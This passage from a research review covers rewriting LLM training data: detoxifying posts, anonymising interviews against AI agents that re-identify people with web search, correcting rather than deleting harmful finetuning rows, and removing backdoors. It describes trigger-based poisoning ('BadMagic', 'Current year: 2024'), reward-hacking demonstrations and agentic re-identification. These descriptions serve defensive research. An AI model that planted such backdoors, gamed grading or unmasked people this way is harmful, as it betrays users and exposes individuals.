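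Rewriting can also leave false claims in place. In one published example, a user asserts, between insults, that no left-leaning voters in England supported Brexit. The rewritten message drops the insults but repeats the claim in the tone of a news report, because the prompt didn't include instructions about false claims. Removing the insults gives readers less reason to distrust the message and makes a quality filter less likely to reject it. The rewriter sometimes changed the meaning as well. In one pair, an insult aimed at the voters of two parties became a statement that those voters hold similar views.

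A rewriter may also refuse to handle such text. When *LLM in the Loop* (2025) asked two OpenAI models to rephrase 20 toxic texts, GPT-4o rephrased 14 and GPT-4o mini rephrased 16. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but a pipeline needs to check for refusals, or replies such as "I can't help with that" will end up in the training data.

To test whether the knowledge in the posts survived rewriting, Jiang and colleagues had Gemini turn the facts in each pair into quiz questions, such as which restaurant has a Grand Slam menu (Denny's). After finetuning on the rewritten posts, Flash 8B answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly. An online summary of the paper gives the model's score before finetuning as 88%. If that is right, the model could already answer most of the questions, and finetuning reduced its wrong answers from about 600 to about 400.

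The quiz shows that a model can learn something from the cleaned posts, but not how much knowledge the rewriting lost, because nobody finetuned a model on the original posts and gave it the same questions. Gemini also wrote the questions in the same pass as the rewrites, so a fact it overlooked would probably be missing from both. And some of the "facts" are dubious. One answer states that multinational mining companies operate in Africa, based on an anonymous user's guess that they would move there to avoid a tax.

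Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the finetuned model itself wrote toxic text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Detoxification for LLM*. They rewrote a dataset of hate speech with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and finetuned GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, on the result. They then had GPT2-XL continue statements about minority groups, 25 times each, and measured the share of statements for which the classifier Detoxify rated at least one continuation toxic. This share was 54% before finetuning and 48% after finetuning on text that Qwen had rewritten with only a prompt to guide it.

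Shao and colleagues' full method brought the figure down to 18% by adjusting the rewriter's token scores as it generates text. They trained an even smaller model on the original hate speech. If this model gives a token a much higher probability than the rewriter does, the token is likely to be abusive, so the system lowers its score before the rewriter picks the next token. The system produces several rewrites this way and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

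The 18% probably makes the method look better than it is, because Detoxify both helped select the rewrites and graded the finetuned model. The 48% may understate what prompting can do. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the token-level intervention made almost no difference, and larger rewriters generally removed more toxicity, so Gemini Pro 1.5 might do much better from a prompt alone. The study also did not finetune GPT2-XL on the original hate speech for comparison, so it shows that the rewritten text made an existing model less toxic, but not how much toxicity the rewriting kept out.

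### Variety in the text and in the model

To check whether rewriting preserves the variety of real text, Jiang and colleagues compared 10,000 examples each of the original posts, the rewritten posts and the invented conversations. They first measured the average overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of texts, where a lower score means more variety. The originals scored 0.0037, the rewrites 0.0038 and the invented conversations 0.012. The researchers also measured the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A greater distance means more variety, and the rewrites scored slightly higher (1.1) than the originals (1.0) and the invented conversations (0.99).

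The invented conversations shared phrases about three times as often, though their meanings were nearly as varied. Their quality also depends on one prompt, which must have needed adjustment, since it includes an instruction never to choose thumb wrestling as a topic. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Finetuning a model on varied text doesn't guarantee varied output. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the rewritten texts had slightly more distinct three-word sequences, relative to their length, than the originals. In GPT2-XL's output, the same kind of score fell from 0.46 before finetuning to 0.22 after. With prompt-only rewriting it fell to 0.32, so some of the loss may come from finetuning on a narrow dataset, whatever the rewriting method. Shao and colleagues warn that strong detoxification can make a model's writing more cautious and formulaic.

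Some of the forum's style survived in the Google experiment. Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 whether a machine had written Flash 8B's replies. Gemini failed to identify 4% of them as machine-written before finetuning and 31% after. Flash 8B now wrote more like a person chatting online, even though a language model had processed every post it trained on.

### Identifying people from what remains

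A text can reveal who wrote it without containing a private string such as an ID number or password. Suppose a customer sends a support desk three messages. One mentions night shifts at an island's only hospital, another mentions newborn twins, and the third mentions a place in a recent marathon. A rewriter that looks for private strings would leave all three unchanged, but someone who read them together could probably find the customer with a search engine. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of private information that a reader can infer within or across documents to future work.

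Later research has measured it for single documents. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person who had posted about themselves on Reddit. They removed all personal names, then instructed AI models, most with access to web search, to identify the interviewee. They compared ways of anonymising text on 143 interviews whose interviewee had been identified by at least one of 12 model set-ups. The table gives the average success rate of the 12 set-ups after each treatment.

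| Treatment | Characters changed | Interviewee identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing names | – | 75.1% |
| Masking named entities, such as places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking did little because people can often be identified by ordinary phrasing, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time. After masking, at least one set-up still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of the interviews. Paraphrasing helped more, but it changed only 1.5% of the characters, far less than the forum post rewrites did. A more thorough rewrite might protect people better.

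Replacing true details with false ones, the method that hid the incoming chief executives, lowered the success rate the most here. With this method, none of the 12 set-ups named the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, some models identified contradictions between the false details and the rest of the interview, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

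Rewriting works better when someone first finds out what needs to be removed. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, and found 53 whose subjects an AI agent could identify. They anonymised these 53 in several ways and attacked them again with three models. When a standard Microsoft tool was used to mask the interviews, the attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 people. They identified only 10 to 12 after an earlier method was used, in which a language model rewrites the text repeatedly until another model can no longer guess eight attributes, such as age and occupation.

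Li and colleagues' method reduced this to between 0 and 7. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the person, beyond the eight standard attributes. The rewriter then blanks out the risky passages and writes several sets of replacements. One model tries to infer the hidden details from each version, and another scores how much useful content was lost. The system chooses the version that reveals the least and considers lost content only to break ties. This is generative data refinement with a much stricter criterion, and the chosen versions kept 72% to 76% of the information that the researchers wanted for analysis.

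Both studies deliberately used interviews known to be identifiable, so their percentages don't apply to text in general. Only about 4% of the 1,250 published interviews were identifiable to begin with. That share may grow, and a rewritten dataset that resists today's models may be vulnerable to next year's, because attackers are improving quickly. In the tests by Wen and Li, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the 143 untreated interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95%.

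For finetuning, the privacy risk also depends on who sees the text. The attackers in these studies read the interviews themselves, as anyone could if a developer published or shared the rewritten dataset. People who only use the finetuned model see what it generates, so their chance of identifying someone depends on how much of its training text it repeats. Neither study finetuned a model on the rewritten interviews to measure this repetition.

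A developer who wants a guarantee can turn to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the data or to the training process. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ only in one person's data,

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{A}(D_1))}{P(\mathcal{A}(D_2))} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, including a person's data can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. Rewriting offers no such limit. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, the guarantee protects individuals, not secrets that many people share. If hundreds of emails at an AI company mention the size of its unreleased model, removing one employee's emails changes almost nothing, so a differentially private model may still learn the number. A rewriter can remove the number from every email if it recognises it as secret each time. Li and colleagues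 note that the noise in differentially private rewriting often alters text token by token, which can make it much harder to read and analyse.

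## Correcting harmful answers compared with deleting them

When a response gives harmful advice, the developer can delete the row or correct it. Deletion is simpler and needs no rewriter, so correction is worthwhile only if it brings some extra benefit. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (September 2026), the independent researcher Jacob Epifano compared the two methods on the same rows.

### The same rows, deleted or corrected

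Epifano finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on 6,849 medical questions with bad answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano randomly selected a quarter of the bad rows (1,712). One version of the dataset kept these rows unchanged, another left them out, and a third paired their questions with corrected answers. Everything else stayed the same. Epifano repeated the comparison with a tenth and with half of the bad rows, and trained every version three times with different random seeds.

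The rewriter, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, received each question with its bad answer and had to answer the question accurately and safely for the same situation. It had to keep the original's format and tone and stay within 25% of its length. It also had to give real advice instead of a referral, because otherwise it could make every answer safe by telling the patient to see a doctor, and the student would learn to do the same.

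A judge model rated how bad the advice was, from 0 to 100, and the mean fell from 81.0 for the original answers to 1.7 for the corrections. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, still rated 14 of the 1,712 corrections (0.8%) above 50. These stayed in the training data because the check accepted or rejected each batch as a whole. Under a stricter threshold that also caught milder faults, one judge failed 0.5% of the corrections and the other failed 7.9%. So the corrections are far better than the originals, but some probably still contain errors.

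Each finetuned model then answered 56 open questions, 20 times per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers. The table gives the misaligned-answer rates, averaged over the three seeds.

| Bad rows treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A tenth | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad advice removed about a third of the misaligned answers, while deleting half of the bad advice removed less than a tenth.

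Three seeds give only a rough idea of the size of these effects. If the difference between two versions has mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$ across the three seeds, its 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx \bar{d} \pm 2.5\,s$$

A difference therefore has to be about two and a half times its spread across seeds before the interval excludes zero. Correcting a quarter of the rows beat deleting them by 7.3 percentage points (interval 1.5 to 13.2), and correcting half beat deleting them by 12.3 points (10.0 to 14.5). For a tenth of the rows, the lead of 3.6 points could be chance. The effect of deleting a quarter is also unclear, since its interval runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0. Epifano calls such results unresolved and does not claim that deletion has no effect.

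Correction also improved the model's medical answers more than deletion did. A judge scored answers to 200 held-out medical questions from 0 to 100 against a good reference answer. The original Qwen model scored 85.5, and finetuning on the untouched mixture lowered its score to roughly 22. Correcting a quarter of the bad rows raised the score by 17.3 points, while deleting them raised it by 4.5, so even the corrected model still answered poorly. With half of the bad rows corrected, the model scored 26.1 points higher than with the same share deleted. In similar experiments with GPT-4o, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varied the share of correct answers and found that at least half had to be correct before the model recovered its performance in the subject.

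Every model Epifano tested on multiple-choice medical exams scored within about one point of the original model, including models finetuned on the unedited bad advice. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the data was harmless.

### Why the remaining rows undo a deletion

The loss described at the start of the report explains much of the difference. Every medical answer in the original dataset is bad, so after a quarter of them are deleted, training still rewards only bad medical answers. If a quarter are corrected instead, a model that fitted the data exactly would give good medical advice about a quarter of the time.

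Deletion does reduce the share of bad rows in the dataset as a whole, because the chat examples remain. If a developer treats a fraction $f$ of the bad rows in a half-and-half mixture, the share of bad rows becomes

$$\text{deletion: } \frac{1-f}{2-f} \qquad\qquad \text{correction: } \frac{1-f}{2}$$

Deleting half of the bad rows leaves a dataset that is 33% bad advice, while correcting a quarter of them leaves one that is 37.5% bad advice. Yet the misaligned-answer rate was lower after the correction (19.5%) than after the deletion (26.3%). The share of bad advice therefore can't explain the misalignment rate on its own, and the good answers must also affect it.

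Training every model for the same number of steps put deletion at a slight disadvantage, because models with smaller datasets went over the remaining rows more than once. With half of the bad rows deleted, each remaining row was used about 1.3 times. But even counting these repeats, the model trained after the larger deletion was trained on fewer bad answers than the one trained after the smaller correction.

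Bad advice is also redundant. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing a random 20% of a dataset of bad career advice barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, and training on a random 5%, about 300 rows, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. That dataset contained only bad advice, and more rows may well be needed when the bad advice is mixed with ordinary chat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data in the mixture. Still, if a few hundred rows can produce the full effect, deleting a few thousand out of 6,849 leaves plenty to produce it.

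Deletion works well when it removes nearly all the harmful examples. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half of the mixture at random lowered the rate only to 13.9%. When a judge model chose the 6,000 rows to remove, 5,837 of them were financial advice, and the rate fell to zero. Epifano never treated more than half of the bad rows, so the advantage of correction applies to datasets in which a lot of bad advice goes unnoticed. A developer who can find 97% of the bad advice could eliminate the misaligned answers by deleting it, but the model would not learn good financial advice from the deleted questions.

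### What the new answers have to contain

Correcting a row gives the student new wording, better advice, the style of a different model and more good data in total. Epifano ran a series of controls to separate the effects of these changes.

The first possibility is that any new wording would help, perhaps by breaking up phrases that the bad answers share. As a test, the rewriter paraphrased a tenth of the bad answers, with instructions to preserve every claim, including the false ones. The misaligned-answer rate was 29.6% with the paraphrases, 28.5% with the untouched data, and 24.8% when the same rows were corrected. A judge rated the paraphrases as bad as the originals, although the rewriter sometimes made them worse, in one case changing "often considered harmless" to "completely safe". The interval for the effect of paraphrasing runs from a fall of 1.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so a small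 benefit is possible, but there is no sign of one as large as correction gave.

The benefit does not seem to depend on this particular rewriter, or on corrections staying close to the bad answer. The dataset included a good answer to every question, which GPT-4o had written alongside the bad one. Using these good answers for a tenth of the rows gave a rate of 25.1%, compared with 24.8% for the rewriter's corrections. With three seeds, the true difference could still be up to about three points in either direction.

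The remaining controls concern the questions. In most of them, Epifano deleted the selected quarter of the bad rows and added 1,712 good answers to other questions, so the dataset kept its original size.

| Treatment of the selected quarter | Misaligned-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 28.5% |
| Deleted | 26.8% |
| Deleted, with human answers to unrelated questions added | 26.3% |
| Deleted, with correct answers to new medical questions added | 23.1% |
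| Untouched, with the rewriter's answers to unrelated questions added | 22.7% |
| Deleted, with the rewriter's answers to unrelated questions added | 21.8% |
| Corrected | 19.5% |

The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and covered home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The human answers were the ones that the original askers had accepted. The rewriter produced two sets of its own versions, one under a neutral instruction and one with an added request to answer as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm. The safety request lowered the misaligned-answer rate by 0.85 points more than the neutral instruction, so the two counted as equivalent under the margin that Epifano had set in advance. In the table, 21.8% is for the neutral version and 22.7% is for the version with the safety request.

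### Is it only the extra good data?

These controls support an objection to the headline result. Deletion only removes the harmful answers, while correction also adds 1,712 good ones. Those good answers might work just as well anywhere in the dataset, in which case correcting the harmful rows has no special benefit.

The objection is mostly right for misaligned answers. Correction lowered their rate by 9.0 points. Deleting the same rows and adding the rewriter's answers to other questions achieved 60% to 75% of that reduction, even when the questions were about bicycles and pets. Adding such answers without deleting anything achieved 64% of it.

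The rest of the benefit may come from correcting the harmful rows themselves, but this is less certain. In the first three seeds, correction beat good answers to new medical questions by 3.7 points, a difference consistent enough to be statistically significant. Epifano then ran three more seeds, as planned, and found a larger gap of 6.6 points, but it varied too much between seeds to be significant. Both sets of runs favour correction, so there is probably a real difference of a few points.

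The objection is weaker for the quality of medical answers. A model trained on correct answers to new medical questions scored 6.6 points lower than one trained on corrected rows. When the rewriter's answers to unrelated questions were added to the untouched dataset, medical answers did not measurably improve. A developer who cares about the original task therefore has a good reason to correct the rows, and correction also avoids having to find new questions. A developer who only wants fewer misaligned answers could replace the bad rows with good data of almost any kind.

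The human answers lowered the rate by only 0.5 points compared with plain deletion, while the rewriter's versions lowered it by 5.0. This is surprising because the human answers were presumably good answers to the same questions. Epifano concludes that correct content is what matters, which explains why paraphrasing failed but not why accepted human answers helped so little. Perhaps the rewriter fixed errors in them. Or perhaps its answers sounded like a well-behaved AI assistant and moved the student back toward its earlier manner, regardless of their factual content. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

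### Other models and other kinds of harm

Correction also beat deletion in every other setting that Epifano tried. On Google's Gemma 4 12B, correcting a quarter of the bad medical rows lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5.1 points more than deleting them. Deletion changed the rate by only 0.7 points, with an interval narrow enough to rule out a large effect. With risky financial advice on the Qwen model, correction lowered the rate by 14.9 points more than deletion, but the interval is wide, from 3.4 to 26.4.

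The last setting was reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task well. Epifano finetuned Qwen on 605 demonstrations of this, mixed with as many harmless examples, and scored its behaviour on 150 new tasks that could be gamed. The hacking score, from 0 to 100, was 20.9 for the original model and 63.5 after finetuning. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations made no difference. Replacing the responses in those demonstrations with honest attempts at the same tasks gave a score 21.0 points lower than deleting them did.

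That fell just short of the 21.3 points that Epifano had set in advance as the standard for success, so the paper lists the result as unresolved. The standard was demanding, since it required undoing half of the damage by correcting a quarter of the data. Honest attempts at other tasks worked about as well as honest attempts at the same tasks, which again favours the view that good data helps whichever tasks it covers. The finetuned models hardly ever gave misaligned answers to the 56 open questions, so this test covers only the behaviour that the data directly demonstrated.

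All of the experiments on medical and financial advice trained the model in an unusually restricted way. They used LoRA with a rank of 1 on a single weight matrix $W$ in one layer, which replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + c\,b\,a^\top$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in finetuning and $c$ is a constant. For an input $x$, the output of the matrix changes by $c\,(a^\top x)\,b$. Finetuning can therefore push this output only along the one direction $b$, and the input determines only how far. Bad medical advice and misaligned answers to unrelated questions have to share that direction, which may make both the harm and its correction spread more easily than they would in ordinary finetuning. The reward hacking model used a much larger adapter on every layer, and correction still came out ahead, but nobody has repeated the comparison with all of a model's weights in training, or with a much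 larger model.

### When the trait comes from somewhere else

Deletion can also fail because the model did not learn the trait from the examples that display it. Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included writing in bold, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They took a checkpoint from before the model was trained as an assistant and finetuned it on 25,000 examples. They then ranked the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

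Deleting the top 10% of examples worked no better than deleting examples at random for six of the seven behaviours. The exception was refusal, which deletion did reduce. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a statement that someone's feeling or concern was valid, but the model kept producing such statements after the deletion.

A second experiment suggests why. When Rosser and Lee finetuned the same checkpoint only on coding problems, which rarely discuss anyone's feelings, most of the behaviours still appeared, although some were weaker. They suspect that the checkpoint had already learned how a typical AI assistant talks from chat and reasoning data in an earlier stage of training, and that finetuning on almost any assistant-like text brings out the whole character. Refusal did not increase with coding problems alone, but it came back when they added the examples that their ranking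 had linked to refusal, so the finetuning data probably did teach it.

Before finetuning, the checkpoint gave a usable answer to only about 15% of the test questions, so some of the apparent rise in these behaviours afterwards may have occurred only because the model had begun to answer questions properly. Deletion worked somewhat better when finetuning started from an even earlier checkpoint, one that had not gone through the stage that included chat data, as the explanation predicts.

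Rewriting may not help in these cases either. Rosser and Lee made a precise rewrite, stripping only the bold markers from their training data, and the model still used bold in as many of its answers as before. They describe the test only briefly, and it covers one model and one habit. But removing a trait from the text can't be enough if the model already has the trait and nothing in the new text discourages it. A correction at least gives the model a different behaviour to imitate. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that dropping a small set of prompts had almost no effect on two of Gemini's traits, while replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's answers affected them.

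### Swapping preferences and rewriting web text

Replacing a harmful answer takes especially little work in preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the other. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that this training had introduced into OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series. The model refused to write false rumours about a competitor, but often agreed if the request added "no more than 50 words".

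Many of the pairs behind this seemed to have the wrong answer marked as accepted. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely they matched the fault. Removing the top 30,000 reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in maths. Swapping a pair's labels teaches the model to refuse, which removing the pair does not do. However, swapping had no advantage at the smaller sizes they tested, 3,000 and 12,000 pairs. The largest reduction, 84%, came from deleting every pair that involved the four worst of the twenty models that had written the answers. That fits the financial-advice test, where deletion also did well once it removed nearly all of the source.

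The evidence on pretraining data conflicts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web dataset. They gave each model ordinary safety training, then finetuned it on harmless maths problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
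|---|---|
| All of the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Filtering made the model less safe, apparently because its training data then had no examples of how to deal with harmful material. The rewrites provided such examples by adding explanation and context. One turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. As with the medical corrections, some of the benefit may come from the added explanations, which the experiment doesn't compare with equally good explanations of other subjects.

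Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Beyond Safe Data*, which used an invented world of drugs and their effects. Their models could learn that a drug causes heart failure, as a doctor might need to, but had to refuse when asked which drug would cause it. When attackers wrote the first word of the reply, the model answered 30.6% of such questions if all text that went from the harm to the drug had been deleted, and 43.0% if that text had been rewritten as a warning. After harmless finetuning, these figures were 43.2% and 62.0%.

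The likely reason is that a warning about a dangerous drug still names the drug. The unwanted trait in this setup was knowledge, and a rewrite that changes the tone but keeps the knowledge gives the model more practice with it. Deleting the harmful answers was not enough either, because the model could infer them from the permitted statements. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome cut successful attacks to nearly zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The models had only 135 million parameters and the rewrites followed fixed templates, so these results are weak evidence about real web text. Any rewriter told to preserve facts would still have this problem when the facts themselves are dangerous.

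### Repairing a model after the damage

A developer may discover the bad data only after finetuning. The models trained on the untouched medical mixture gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Epifano then trained each of them for another 107 steps on 1,712 new rows.

| Further training | Misaligned-answer rate | Medical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
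| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | about 75 |

Even training on ordinary chat halved the rate of misaligned answers, and training on corrections nearly eliminated them. The corrections worked almost equally well whether or not they addressed the questions the model had learned to answer badly. As in the earlier experiments, the benefit seems to come from good medical answers in general.

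Chat examples probably helped less because the model could already predict them well. The loss on the chat examples fell only from 0.63 to 0.57, while the loss on the corrections fell from 1.49 to 1.18. The damaged model was bad at predicting good medical advice, so each correction changed it more.

The same 1,712 corrections only reduced the rate to 19.5% when they were mixed with the bad rows from the start. In that case, the model also trained on 5,137 bad answers throughout, which counteracted the corrections. When the corrections came at the end, the model was no longer training on bad answers. This suggests saving good data for last, although Epifano did not test that schedule on a dataset that had already been partly cleaned.

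The repair may also be less complete than the 2.4% figure makes it look. The study did not check whether misalignment returns with further training. It also used only the standard questions, which could miss some misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data can leave misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful examples. The same doubt applies to the models trained on data whose harmful answers were deleted or corrected.

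### Choosing which rows to correct

If a developer can correct only some of the bad rows, it helps to start with the worst. Epifano had a judge model score every row for harmful content, then corrected the highest-scoring quarter of the bad rows. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 3.5 points more on Qwen and 2.2 points more on Gemma than correcting a random quarter did, but it made no difference with financial advice.

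A more elaborate approach is data attribution, which tries to estimate how much each training row contributed to a behaviour. Most versions compare the direction in which training on the row would move the model's weights with the direction that would make misaligned answers more likely. Epifano tried several versions. The best one's predictions of the effects of deletion had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects on the ten groups of rows used to develop it. On 20 new random groups, the correlation was −0.05, no better than guessing.

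Attribution did no better than the judge or random selection when Epifano used it to choose 685 rows for correction. Its selection included 159 harmless rows, and correcting all 685 gave a misaligned-answer rate of 25.1%, compared with 22.3% for the judge's top 685 rows and 24.8% for a random tenth of the bad rows. Attribution took about 12 hours on a high-end chip, and the judge cost a few dollars.

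*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reaches a different conclusion. In its dataset of bad career advice, deleting the 20% of rows with the highest attribution scores lowered the misaligned-answer rate from 45% to about 40%, and deleting the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%. Deleting the rows that a harmfulness classifier rated worst had little effect. The difference between the two studies' tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Epifano's data mixed good and bad rows, so a judge could help a lot just by telling them apart, which Epifano's judge did almost perfectly. Every row in the career-advice dataset is bad, so a filter has to identify the rows that do the most damage.

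Nobody has a good account of what makes a row especially damaging. In the career-advice study, the most influential rows tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting rows by those qualities worked less well than attribution. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o than obviously wrong advice. What makes a row damaging may depend on the model. Attribution scores from one model often agreed poorly with those from another, and for some datasets the correlation was negative, so a developer would have to recompute them for each student.

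Attribution also estimates the effect of deleting a row, but a developer who plans to correct the row needs to know how much the new answer would help. The two can differ, because a row that does little harm might still have a question whose correct answer would teach the model a great deal. The difference hardly matters for a dataset of a few thousand short answers, because a small rewriter can correct every row that a judge flags. It matters more when a doctor has to check each correction.

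## Rewriting data that may have been poisoned

The judge model in Epifano's experiments easily distinguished bad medical advice from ordinary chat. Someone who poisons a dataset can make the bad rows much harder to find. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that flags text to which a language model gives a low probability. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the clean rows, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned rows in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned prompts were more predictable than the clean ones. A developer can rewrite every row, so rewriting doesn't depend on finding the poisoned ones.

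### What a rewrite can break

A backdoor comes from rows that pair a trigger with a bad response. Suppose a poisoned prompt asks how to break into a car, with the word "BadMagic" in the middle, and the response gives full instructions. A rewriter could drop "BadMagic", replace the instructions with a safe answer, or do both.

If the rewrite removes only the trigger, the row still trains the student to give harmful answers to harmful requests. Because the data no longer ties this behaviour to "BadMagic", the student may comply with harmful requests in general. A developer is more likely to notice that in testing, but the model is still unsafe.

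Replacing only the response pairs the trigger with good behaviour, so training works directly against the link the attacker wants between the trigger and bad behaviour. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that read both images and text, using triggers hidden in the images. They finetuned a model on poisoned data, then had it answer the training prompts again while they masked the parts of each image that most influenced its output. This mostly disabled the triggers, so the model gave ordinary answers. They then finetuned the model on these answers paired with the original images, triggers included.

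The attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the planted behaviour, fell from over 90% to typically under 5%. The method also removed backdoors more effectively than retraining on the clean rows alone, much as correcting medical advice worked better than deleting it. But it relies on the trigger depending on a small part of an image, and a text rewriter needs another way to produce good responses.

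### Rewriting with safe examples

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, give the rewriter known-safe examples to follow, a method they call open-book benign rewriting. They took the examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat data. An embedding model turns each example $b$ and each training item $x$ into vectors $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(x)$, and the system retrieves the three examples with the highest cosine similarity to the item:

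$$\frac{\phi(x)^\top \phi(b)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(b)\|}$$

The rewriter receives its instructions, the three examples and the training item, and writes a new version of the item for finetuning.

The rewriter is an open model with 8 billion parameters, modified to refuse less. Its instructions state that an attacker has tampered with the query, even when the item is clean. It must write a short rephrasing without the malicious intent, and it may not refuse.

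The paper does not specify whether the rewriter changes prompts, responses or both. It describes rewriting "training samples", but the instructions mention only a query, and each item in the mathematics is a prompt. If the rewriter changes only prompts, the harmful responses stay in the data, paired with requests that now look innocent. Refusals from the clean rows would also be paired with innocent requests, which could teach the student to refuse too often.

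### What the two theorems prove

Halloran and Bhatt also argue mathematically for using safe examples. They treat the rewriter as having a hidden setting, either benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$), that governs what it writes. Their first theorem is that adding the retrieved examples strictly raises the probability of the benign setting. Their second is that the rewritten text is therefore strictly more likely to be benign than text rewritten without examples.

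The first proof uses Bayes' theorem. Let $c^-$ be the context without examples and $c^+$ the context with examples $b_1, \ldots, b_k$. Then

$$\frac{p(B \mid c^+)}{p(M \mid c^+)} = \frac{p(b_1, \ldots, b_k \mid B)}{p(b_1, \ldots, b_k \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid c^-)}{p(M \mid c^-)}$$

If the examples are more probable under the benign setting, the first factor on the right is greater than 1 and the odds improve. For instance, if the odds without examples are 4 to 1 in favor of the benign setting, its probability is 80%. A factor of 2 raises this to 89%, and a factor of 1.01 raises it to 80.2%. The theorem holds in both cases, so the improvement it guarantees may be too small to be useful.

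The strict inequality depends on the assumption that the examples are more probable under the benign setting. Halloran and Bhatt justify this by noting that they come from a benign collection, but safe text can appear in malicious contexts too. An explanation of how car locks work could come before a thief's question as easily as before a hobbyist's. The formula also ignores any further dependence between the examples and the training item, although the system chose the examples for their similarity to that item.

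Another assumption is that the context affects the output only through the hidden setting. But a rewriter might also copy phrases or facts from the examples, which could make the rewrite better or worse.

The second proof writes the improvement as a product:

$$\big[\Pr(\text{benign text} \mid B, x) - \Pr(\text{benign text} \mid M, x)\big] \cdot \big[p(B \mid c^+) - p(B \mid c^-)\big]$$

The second factor is positive by the first theorem, but the proof assumes only that the first factor is not negative. If the first factor were zero, the examples would make no difference, so the proof doesn't establish the strict inequality. The inequality does follow if the benign setting produces benign text more often than the malicious one does, which is plausible.

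Even with this repair, the theorems do not guarantee anything about the trigger or the finetuned student. "Current year: 2024", one of the triggers in the experiments, is harmless text, so a rewrite could be entirely benign and still contain it. The theorems also don't require the rewrite to keep any wanted content.

### Tests on five backdoors

Halloran and Bhatt ran their experiments on poisoned datasets from the public benchmark in *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Each dataset has 800 rows. Half contain a harmful request with a trigger and a response that complies, and the rest contain a harmful request without a trigger and a refusal.

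Three of the five backdoors use a single trigger: "BadMagic" at a random place in the request, "Discussing OpenAI" at the start, or "Current year: 2024" at the start. In the fourth, each poisoned row contains one of these three triggers, and in the fifth, each contains all three. Halloran and Bhatt finetuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset, and counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger.

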